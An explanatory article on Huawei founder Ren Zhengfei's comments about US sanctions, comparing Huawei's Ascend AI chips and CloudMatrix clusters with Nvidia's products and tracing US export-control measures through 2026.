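# Ren Zhengfei on AI, US sanctions and Huawei's Ascend chips

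## Who is Ren Zhengfei, and what have US sanctions done to Huawei?

Ren Zhengfei is the founder and chief executive of Huawei, a Chinese company that makes telecoms equipment, smartphones and, more recently, processors for training and running AI models. Huawei sells those processors under the name Ascend, and they are China's main substitute for chips from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted Huawei's access to American technology since 2019. Ren has commented on the restrictions since then, and people in both countries treat his comments as evidence of whether the restrictions work.

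Ren is 82. A translated New York Times profile on the Chinese web portal NetEase (网易), *任正非：感谢特朗普！中国芯片超越美国，只是时间问题！* (2026), outlines his career. He grew up in one of China's poorest provinces and lived through the famine of the early 1960s. During the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political persecution that Mao Zedong began in 1966, his father, a teacher, was publicly denounced as a "capitalist roader" and imprisoned in a cowshed. Ren joined the army's engineering corps and rose to deputy director of a research institute. China disbanded the corps in 1983, and four years later he founded Huawei in Shenzhen.

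On paper, Ren shares the running of Huawei with several senior executives, who take turns leading the board as rotating chair for six months each. One is Meng Wanzhou, Ren's daughter and Huawei's chief financial officer. Ren owns only around 1 percent of the company. A trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees, whose "virtual shares" pay them part of the profits but have no outside market. Critics doubt that this gives the staff any real control. Ren can veto major decisions and has the standing of a founder who never left, so it is reasonable to assume that Huawei intends to follow the strategy Ren describes. Ren is a weaker source on the performance or release date of a particular chip, because the rotating chairs, above all Eric Xu, usually make those announcements.

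### Designing a chip and making one

Training an AI model is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. A laptop's main processor has a handful of versatile cores that work through varied instructions quickly. An AI chip has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that multiply at once, next to stacks of fast memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) that keep them supplied with numbers. The more transistors a designer can fit on the chip, and the less power each one draws, the more multiplications the chip can do per second.

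Engineers design such a chip's circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from American firms. The circuits are then printed onto silicon, layer upon layer, in a factory that costs many billions of dollars. Few companies do both the design and the manufacturing. Nvidia designs its processors and pays TSMC to produce them. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes other firms' designs to order. Huawei worked the same way until 2020, when its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chips and TSMC made the best of them. Huawei therefore had strong designers but no advanced factory when the sanctions came.

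The hardest step in the factory is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. A Chinese foundry such as SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, can partly make up for this by printing a single layer in several passes on older machines, but every extra pass takes time and ruins more chips.

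### What each US measure cut off

The first measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), took effect on 16 May 2019. The Bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, the rules on who may buy advanced chips, chipmaking machines and related technology. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive American goods and technology only with a licence. The rule added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon. Suppliers then needed a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and officials would refuse applications by default. A committee of several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The Bureau cited a 13-count indictment in New York, which accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran,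 among other things. Three months later, the Bureau added 46 more affiliates.

The listing restricted Huawei's purchases from American firms. Huawei had been buying $2.5 billion of chips a year from Intel, according to company figures reported by 网易. New Huawei phones also lost Google's apps. Despite the presumption of refusal, the Commerce Department licensed some sales, including Intel processors for laptops, and withdrew some of those licences only in 2024.

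It also let TSMC go on shipping chips that it made in Taiwan to HiSilicon designs, because they did not count as American products. In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed that gap by requiring foundries anywhere in the world to get a licence to make Huawei's designs if they used certain American tools or software. Practically every advanced foundry uses American machines. In August 2020 the department extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy an equivalent off the shelf. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

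This measure probably did Huawei the most direct harm. Revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, although part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council, recalls in the NetEase (网易) translation that officials thought they might be dealing Huawei a fatal blow. But revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024, and Huawei now spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development.

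In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed controls on China as a whole, requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips and for the equipment that makes advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim of the controls since then as limiting Chinese companies' access to compute, the computing power that frontier AI models need. SMIC lost access to American equipment for its most advanced lines, which made Huawei's Ascend chips harder to produce. But Chinese AI companies lost access to Nvidia's best processors at the same time, which gave them a reason to consider Ascend. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the equipment rules again and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had relied on foreign makers to supply.

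The US government turned to Huawei's customers on 13 May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that anyone using advanced Chinese AI chips risked enforcement action. The Bureau considered the chips "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on a standing rule against dealing in goods that one knows were produced or moved in breach of export law. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the three Huawei models that the Bureau named: the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The threat had limited force inside China, but a data centre in the Gulf or South-East Asia that also wanted to keep buying from Nvidia had to take it more seriously. Four weeks later Ren told the *People's Daily* that Huawei's chips were a generation behind.

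US policy has also eased in part. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for American firms to get licences to sell some advanced chips to China. A maker could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to customers in the United States, and buyers had to screen for unauthorised remote users.

The next measure also concerned remote use. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). According to Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute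 to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, which makes a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

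If the remote-access provision works, it will deprive Huawei's potential customers of an alternative, though it takes nothing from Huawei itself. Another part of the same rule affects Huawei's supply. It gives foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip ordered by an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which makes it harder for a front company to order chips on someone else's behalf.

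### The verdict of November 2026

The indictment that the Bureau cited in 2019 reached a jury in the autumn of 2026, after prosecutors had added charges of trade-secret theft. On 24 November, after a trial of more than two months, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that Huawei had operated as a criminal enterprise. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that sentencing will follow in September 2027 and that the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

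The bank fraud charges stem from Huawei's business in Iran, which prosecutors said the company had hidden from HSBC and other banks. Canadian police arrested Ren's daughter, Meng Wanzhou, on a US warrant in December 2018, and she fought extradition for nearly three years before reaching a deal with prosecutors and flying home. The jury saw a statement from that deal in which Meng acknowledged that Huawei had done business in Iran illegally, according to *China's Huawei convicted in US trial over concealing Iran business from banks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The defence replied that the banks had known about the business all along. The trade-secret evidence included Cisco source code in Huawei routers and a piece of a T-Mobile testing robot that, prosecutors said, a Huawei employee had slipped into a backpack. None of the episodes reported from the trial concerns Ascend.

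Huawei will appeal. *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the racketeering acquittal "vindicates our consistent position over the past eight years". Huawei also called the convictions "without legal or factual merit". Its claim of vindication has some merit, because the racketeering count tied all the allegations together, but it does not extend to the Iran convictions, which support the reason the Bureau gave for adding Huawei to the Entity List in 2019. The commercial effect may be small. In *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026), Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that Huawei had grown despite years of sanctions.

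### Where Ren speaks, and to whom

Ren's public statements reach outsiders by three routes.

The *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's official newspaper (Lim, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, 2025). Its editors decide what to ask and what to print, and they have their own views on technology. Self-reliance, the aim of designing and making key technology without foreign suppliers, is an old theme there. ChinaFile's *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), a review of a book about Huawei, recalls that in 1970 the paper celebrated workers who built transistors with little formal training, and told readers that a nation dependent on imported technology could never shine. An interview with Ren in the *People's Daily* is good evidence of what Huawei and the Party were content to publish, but poorer evidence of what Ren would tell Huawei's engineers. An admission of weakness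 in such an interview deserves somewhat more weight than a boast, though it can also be useful, for instance to a company that wants Washington to worry about it less.

Ren's talks to staff, which Huawei circulates internally and which then reach the Chinese press, sound franker. In one such text from August 2022, he told employees to put survival first and to make sure that everyone in the company felt the cold. But he may also choose his tone to motivate staff, sounding gloomy when he wants them to cut costs or hopeful when he wants them to persevere. Talks can be released months after he gives them, and nobody outside Huawei knows what the company edited out or which talks it withheld.

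Foreign journalists can press Ren for an answer in interviews. He gave a burst of these in 2019, after years of near silence, and Huawei published transcripts of many, so readers can check a quotation against the question that prompted it. The 2026 *New York Times* interview is a reported article in which the journalists chose the quotations. Stan (2026), in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, points out that Ren spoke in October and that the newspaper published the interview on 26 November, two days after the verdict. Ren was therefore not responding to the convictions or the remote-access rule.

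Translation also makes Ren's exact words uncertain. The English article quotes him as saying that Huawei had become "a company of our own country". The Chinese translation of that article in 网易 describes a company "truly" belonging to our own country. The translator added "truly", and a later article that quotes the Chinese text will attribute the word to Ren.

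## What did Ren mean when he said Huawei's chips were a generation behind?

Ren made the remark to *People's Daily* reporters at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, and the newspaper ran the interview on its front page on 10 June 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in London. Jianli Yang, a commentator on Chinese politics, argues that the Party had previously reserved such prominence for its own top leaders, and that Xi Jinping must have approved the interview and probably arranged it. Xi's personal role is a guess, but the editors very likely consulted someone senior before putting a businessman's views on chips on the front page that day.

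Most of the interview was about basic research, and chips first came up when the reporters asked how the US warning about Ascend had affected Huawei. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025), an annotated translation, includes a news report that one Chinese data-centre firm had stopped a small order of Huawei chips after the warning, and that executives at ByteDance and Tencent feared American scrutiny if they bought any. Ren told the reporters that Huawei was only one of many Chinese chip companies and that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. "Our single chips still lag behind the US by a generation," he went on, in Global Times' English text, *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025). He said Huawei used mathematics to compensate for physics, non-Moore methods for Moore's law, and clusters for single chips, and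 that the results were good enough for practical use.

Later, when discussing China's advantages in AI, Ren sounded far more confident. He said there was "no need to worry about the chip issue", because with stacking and clustering "computational results can match the most advanced global standards". Schneider interrupts the translation here to ask what had happened to the earlier worries.

News reports emphasized different halves of Ren's statement. Caixin's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won't Hold China Back* (2025) led with his confidence, and Semafor's *Huawei chips 'one generation behind' US, CEO says* (2025) led with his admission. Semafor also strengthened the admission to "at least a generation" and treated it as largely confirming a report that Ascend chips overheated, which Ren had not mentioned. In the state-run *China Daily*, Ma (2025) wrote in *Huawei founder remains optimistic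 despite US curbs* that Ren conceded a one-generation lag in "single-chip performance". The Chinese sentence in People's Daily's *The More Open a Country Is* (2025) contains only "single chips" and "one generation", so Ren never specified what kind of generation he meant.

Ren's two statements can both be true because one is about a single chip and the other is about what many chips can do together. If an Ascend chip works a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, four of them can in principle finish a job sooner than one Nvidia chip, provided the job divides well, the chips can exchange data quickly, and the buyer has enough chips and electricity. This comparison ignores cost. Even if those conditions are met, "practical" is a much lower standard than matching the best in the world, and Ren gave no figures for either.

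### What counts as a generation

Chip engineers often use "generation" to mean a step in the manufacturing process, and in that sense Ren was almost exactly right. Huawei's best chip in mid-2025, the Ascend 910C, was made on a 7-nanometre process, while Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips used the next full step, the 5-nanometre class. (The names no longer correspond to any length on the chip.) But *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), found that Taiwan's TSMC had made the vast majority of 910B and 910C chips, on about $500 million of wafers that Huawei obtained through another company, Sophgo, despite the sanctions. SMIC could also make 7-nanometre chips, but with lower yields. So the one-generation gap describes what Huawei's designers achieved with a foreign factory they were not supposed to use.

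The 910C is harder to place when judged by design. It combines two 910B processors in one package, according to TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests*. Blackwell also joins two pieces of silicon, so Huawei was not behind in that respect, but it was behind in the number formats its chip could handle. AI models tolerate rounding, so they can use shorter numbers, and a chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second each time the numbers halve in length. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 added 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Blackwell added 4-bit ones. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper by Huawei's engineers, describes how the 910C handles 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers. The engineers argue that 8-bit integers work about as efficiently as 8-bit floating-point numbers,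 which would put the 910C's number formats level with the H100's and one step short of Blackwell's.

That leaves performance, which matters most to a buyer. The table compares the chips by total processing performance, the measure US export rules use. The inputs come from TechPowerUp for the 910C and the GB200's Blackwell chip, from the research group Epoch AI for the B300 and the Ascend 950DT, and from Nvidia's specifications for the H100.

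| Chip | Available from | Total processing performance | Compared with H100 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 2024–25 | 12,500 | 0.8 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell (in GB200) | late 2024 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4 TB/s |

In June 2025, Huawei's best chip performed slightly worse than Nvidia's previous generation and less than a third as well as the current one. Ren's description, "a generation behind", was fair, though it slightly understated the gap.

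### Three substitutes for a better chip

Ren did not explain his three substitutions, but Huawei's paper contains plausible examples of each. "Mathematics for physics" probably means using methods that demand less of the hardware. Zuo and colleagues rounded the numbers inside DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese large language model, to 8-bit integers, which cut the amount of data the chips had to move. They found its accuracy on 16 benchmarks comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service. They also split requests into two batches, so that the chips could compute one while exchanging data for the other.

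Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, mostly because manufacturers keep shrinking them. Huawei cannot keep up with this shrinking without EUV machines. "Non-Moore" methods are other ways to gain speed, such as putting several pieces of silicon in one package or shortening the distance that data travels. *Huawei's 18-tier pagoda challenges Nvidia's chip-scaling playbook* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei has since developed this into a general argument that system design now matters more than transistor size. Huawei promotes this argument as the Tau Scaling Law.

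Nvidia can use both substitutes too, so they raise Huawei's performance without narrowing the gap. DeepSeek first used the two-batch trick on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia packs more silicon into each package with every generation, in addition to using smaller transistors.

Huawei has gone further than Nvidia in clustering, which means linking many chips to work together. When chips share a model, each holds only part of it, and they must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. An ordinary AI server holds eight chips, with fast links inside the box and much slower links between boxes. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, in 48 such boxes, through a single fast network. It takes up 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Zuo and colleagues report that communicating between boxes rather than inside one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than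 a millionth of a second of delay. According to SemiAnalysis, the system has 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

### CloudMatrix 384 against the GB200 NVL72

Nvidia's equivalent in mid-2025 was the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. In 16-bit arithmetic an Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion operations per second and a Blackwell chip 2,500 trillion. Multiplied out:

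- CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 780 trillion ≈ 300,000 trillion operations per second, or 300 petaflops.
- GB200 NVL72: 72 × 2,500 trillion = 180,000 trillion, or 180 petaflops.

Huawei's system therefore does about 1.7 times as much computation with 5.3 times as many chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that it draws 4.1 times the power, so it uses roughly 2.5 times as much energy for each operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gave a figure of 2.3 from the same firm's analysis, so the estimate has moved a little. BestHub, a technology site, gives SemiAnalysis's figure for the whole system as close to 500 kilowatts, which works out at about 1.7 joules per trillion operations, compared with 0.7 for Nvidia.

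So Ren's second claim holds when one Ascend system is compared with one Nvidia rack in 16-bit arithmetic. The claim is weaker for shorter number formats, because Nvidia's rack runs faster still in those, as heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* points out. The rack reaches about 720 petaflops at four bits. The Ascend system supports nothing shorter than eight bits, and the efficiency figures in Huawei's paper imply about 580 petaflops at that precision.

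The bigger weakness is that the comparison sets one Huawei system against one NVL72 rack, when an American company can use more than one. Two NVL72 racks would provide 360 petaflops from 144 chips, outperforming the CloudMatrix on about half the power. The CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can build a very large computer out of weaker chips, which is impressive engineering, but Huawei chose 384 chips as the size of the product.

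Zuo and colleagues also measured the chips' speed at running a real model, DeepSeek-R1. Each Ascend chip generated 1,943 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 per chip on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. This is decent evidence for Ren's claim of practical results, and again puts the Ascend about level with Nvidia's previous generation. But Huawei ran the test on its own hardware, with software tuned for that one model, and compared the results with numbers published by others. It published no comparison with Blackwell. According to Tom's Hardware, a Huawei scientist said the paper's purpose was "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem".

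### What clustering cannot fix

Heavy electricity use is the obvious drawback of clustering, though perhaps the least serious one in China. SemiAnalysis argues that China has power to spare but is short of silicon, so a design that wastes power to gain speed suits it. But clustering uses more silicon too. The 910C and the Blackwell chip each carry eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a CloudMatrix needs 3,072 stacks where Nvidia's rack needs 576. This memory is what Huawei finds hardest to get. Clustering makes a customer's machine faster, but it doesn't increase the total compute Huawei can supply. Huawei's Eric Xu conceded in September 2026 that "we don't have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a reprinted company release.

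Communication between chips gets harder as a cluster grows. In the CloudMatrix, as in Nvidia's rack, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, though each Ascend has less than half the bandwidth of a Blackwell chip. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot maintain this in its next system, which links up to 8,192 chips in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in total. Traffic between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei quotes 1 terabyte per second per chip, but this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly at the far end. The company has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system performs.

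Programmers can reduce the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. This works well for the popular "mixture of experts" design, and less well for other workloads. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many small sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, so engineers can spread the sub-networks over hundreds of chips that exchange short messages.

This depends heavily on Huawei's software, and experts disagree about how good it is. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, years behind. It cites DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis are more positive. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, they call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed"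 after testing a newer chip and examining the Ascend tools that DeepSeek released in September 2026. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since running a finished model is much easier than training a new one. Huawei counts more than 40 models trained from scratch on Ascend, though the count gives little indication of their size.

### The gap in 2026

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, is about a third weaker than the 910C before it on the scale in the table. If "a generation" were a fixed distance, the 950 should have roughly matched Blackwell. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's research, Somala and Bye (2026) put its performance at half that of an H100 and a seventh that of a B300, and judge Huawei to be four years behind.

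The likely reason is manufacturing. Epoch AI notes that Huawei cut the two main pieces of silicon from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei depends on SMIC instead of a stock of TSMC wafers. Even so, Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of the silicon and memory meets the target specification, so Huawei sells many weaker variants. The 950 is a better measure than the 910C of what China can make for itself, and by that measure the gap was always more than one generation.

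The on-paper figures leave out some improvements. The 950 can use 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, and the 950DT version has half the memory bandwidth of a B300, a much smaller gap than in computation. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax reported 1,589 tokens per second per chip for its M4 model on the 950DT, level with rival models on Nvidia's GB300, which uses B300 chips (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). M4 moves part of its working memory onto ordinary solid-state drives to save scarce high-bandwidth memory, an example of using mathematics to make up for physics. But MiniMax compared different models on different chips, and a leaner model would also run faster on Nvidia's.

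Forecasts for 2027 are worse for Huawei. Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to reach about 17.5 times, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects 17 times. These forecasts depend on launch dates that keep changing. In September 2026 Wang Tao, a rotating chair like Xu, announced that the Ascend 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (黄, 2026, *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*). Epoch AI cites reports that some of Nvidia's 2027 systems have been delayed to 2028.

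Meanwhile, Huawei has promised ever larger clusters. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 Xu said he was confident the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD would remain the most powerful system of its kind for years. Huawei claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming rack, which holds 72 of the new Rubin chips. The Atlas would use 114 times as many chips to achieve this, so by Huawei's figures each Ascend chip would provide about a seventeenth of the computing power of a Rubin chip.

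The 6.7-times ratio also applies to the full-size system Huawei planned, with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. 星島日報 used the ratio in its headline, *昇騰950算力是英偉達同級別6.7倍* (2026), when Huawei first showed an Ascend 950 system to the public in July 2026. But two months later 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, for the state news agency Xinhua, gave 1,024 chips as the maximum for that generation. A system of that size would have slightly less computing power than Nvidia's rack. The next generation's Ascend 960 supernode will link 4,096 chips for up to 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in 8-bit arithmetic, according to 杨 (2026) in *2026华为全联接大会*. That is roughly what Huawei had planned for the full-size Ascend 950 system.

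Customers have more modest systems so far. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), the more than 1,000 supernodes that Huawei counts as deployed are 910C systems. Wang said that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use at scale, but Xu told journalists the same day that the training version was still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin around the turn of the year. Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Clusters have not yet brought China's results level with the most advanced in the world. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

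### Did Ren have a reason to understate?

Some readers in 2025 suspected that Ren was deliberately playing down Huawei's strength. Schneider argues that Huawei and the Chinese government had "every incentive to sandbag", or pretend to be weaker than they were. If Washington believed that Huawei posed little threat, it might ease the controls on chipmaking equipment, or neglect to enforce them, and think it had conceded little. Tom's Hardware's *'Our single chips still lag behind the US by a generation'* likewise interprets the interview as a deliberate show of vulnerability, and perhaps a sign that Beijing was ready to compromise on trade.

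Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had the opposite incentive. He wanted permission to sell Nvidia's chips in China, and a strong Huawei helped his case that a ban would hand the market to a capable rival. Ma reports that Huang had recently told Bloomberg that Huawei's technology, including the 910C and the CloudMatrix, competed with Nvidia's H200 and Grace Blackwell products. Huang also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 to 50 percent, a figure that Schneider notes is hard to confirm.

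According to the measurements, Ren was mostly not understating the performance of Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis had written that Huawei was "a generation behind in chips" in April 2025, two months before Ren said so, and it had no reason to flatter or reassure Washington. Ren and Huang each chose the unit of comparison that suited him. Huang's claim was true of the CloudMatrix as a whole but exaggerated for the single chip, which was slower than even the H100.

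The sandbagging theory has two other problems. If Ren had been trying to look harmless, he would hardly have added, in the same interview, that clusters could match the best in the world. Admitting weakness is also a poor argument against export controls, because supporters can cite it as proof that the controls work, as the Council on Foreign Relations does when it uses Huawei's widening deficit as a reason to keep them. Ren may well have chosen a modest tone with the London talks in mind, and his editors almost certainly had the talks in mind when they chose the page. But Huawei kept making the same admission when it had products to sell. Launching the new clusters in September 2026, Xu told foreign journalists that Huawei's chips "may be less advanced", and that their advantage was that nobody could cut off the supply.

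## Why does Ren say sanctions will leave China stronger in chips?

In 2019 Ren was offering to make Huawei more dependent on American suppliers. That September, four months after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, he told the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman that the two sides could find a way out. He said Huawei could buy more chips from Qualcomm and Intel and more software from Google and Microsoft, and could fund American professors without claiming their results. Huawei (2019) published the transcript in a volume that opens with an image of a Soviet warplane, full of bullet holes but still flying, and a slogan about scars making thick skin. Huawei was already promoting the idea that injury toughens, although the image shows a plane surviving damage rather than becoming stronger because of it.

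For the next few years Ren talked mainly about survival. He told the *New York Times* in 2026 that survival had been Huawei's first thought after the sanctions, according to the translation in 网易, which matches what he told staff in 2022. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that Huawei was still struggling.

Ren sounded more confident in 2025. On 17 February Xi Jinping held a symposium with the heads of leading technology companies, where Schneider notes that Ren had the seat of honour. Ren reportedly assured Xi that China's chip shortage had become less worrying, though this account is second-hand and so weaker evidence than his interviews. In June he told the *People's Daily* that a unified Chinese market would "certainly break through all blockades".

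By October 2026 Ren was thanking Donald Trump, who had imposed the sanctions. "Pass on our thanks to him," he told two *New York Times* reporters at Huawei's headquarters, according to Stan, who quotes the article. He acknowledged that building an advanced chip supply chain was very hard, but said it was only a matter of time before China overtook the United States.

The thanks were partly a joke at Trump's expense, but Ren's position had changed in a way that suits Huawei's circumstances. In 2019 the company could still hope to win back its suppliers by being a good customer. By 2026 it had little prospect of that, and it was selling AI chips to Chinese companies that could not easily buy Nvidia's.

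### How the sanctions are supposed to help

Ren has made his argument in pieces. Losing foreign suppliers forced Huawei to find or build replacements, which had a ready market because other Chinese companies had lost their suppliers too. Basic research would supply the discoveries China needs to get ahead.

Huawei has gone furthest with substitution in phones. It says its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, contains nothing made in the United States (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). Amir points out that Huawei had already declared its phones free of American parts in 2019. The claim also covers only components, so the chip could still have been made with American machines.

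Beijing did much to create the market. The South China Morning Post reports that a Chinese security investigation into Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, amounted to an import ban. China then kept out the stronger H200 after Washington had agreed to allow its export. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips, six days after Jensen Huang had called that prospect "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

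Epoch AI describes how this could help Huawei beyond the revenue. When AI developers run demanding work on Ascend chips, they find software faults for Huawei to fix, and Huawei's engineers learn early what the next models will need. Nvidia built much of its software lead this way. But Huawei has barely begun this process, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

So Ren has good reason to be grateful for the limits on selling Nvidia chips to China, though not for those on chipmaking equipment and memory. But Beijing has shown that it can keep Nvidia out on its own, and Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

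### Research, education and talent

Ren told the *People's Daily* that Huawei spends about 180 billion yuan a year on research and development, roughly a fifth of its 2024 revenue. About 120 billion goes to product development, which managers assess against targets, and the other 60 billion goes to basic research, which has no targets. Without basic research, he said, China would make no breakthroughs and would "never catch up with the U.S.", in Schneider's translation.

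Ren's case for basic research is partly about cost. He says the price of a foreign product includes the research behind it, so China pays for basic research whether or not it does any, and might as well pay its own scientists. He expects the work to take 10 or 20 years, or longer. His example was Luo Dengyi, an agricultural scientist who found in the 1940s that a wild fruit from Guizhou was extremely rich in vitamin C. The fruit became the basis of a local industry only decades later.

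A third of the budget is an unusually large share for a company to spend without targets. Ren did not define basic research, and he may have been counting applied work that has no deadline. Even if he was using the term broadly, the sum spent on basic research would still be large, and few companies under this much pressure would protect it.

When the reporters asked about Huawei's main difficulties, Ren said the real bottlenecks were education and the supply of talent. He was relaxed about software, because it consists of mathematics and code that no foreign government can withhold. That is a fair point about access, but it doesn't address the software's quality. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

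Talent may well decide who leads in 2040, but the main limit on Huawei's output now is a lack of high-bandwidth memory. The talent argument is also an awkward reason to be grateful for sanctions, since trade restrictions don't train physicists. The headline of the 2025 interview was Ren's remark that the more open China became, the more it would progress. If so, being cut off should hold China back in some ways, even if it also makes people work harder.

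### The Tau Scaling Law

Huawei's main technical answer to the sanctions is the Tau Scaling Law, its plan to improve chips by shortening signal delays instead of relying on ever smaller transistors. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented it at an engineering conference on 25 May 2026. Ren endorsed it in July, in remarks on Huawei's intranet that also serve as the preface to a book. He called it "the only path forward for Huawei to break the siege", according to *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026). He said other manufacturers had several paths to choose from, but Huawei's staff had spent six years carving out this one. That puts the start of the work in 2020, when Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier.

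Tau (τ) is the usual symbol for a delay in a circuit. A wire on a chip resists current and also stores a little charge, so the voltage at the far end takes time to change. The delay is roughly the resistance times the capacitance, the wire's ability to store charge:

τ ≈ R × C

A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so doubling the length makes the delay about four times as long. Designers break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, but these take up space and use power. Since a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path allows, shortening a few critical wires can speed up the whole chip.

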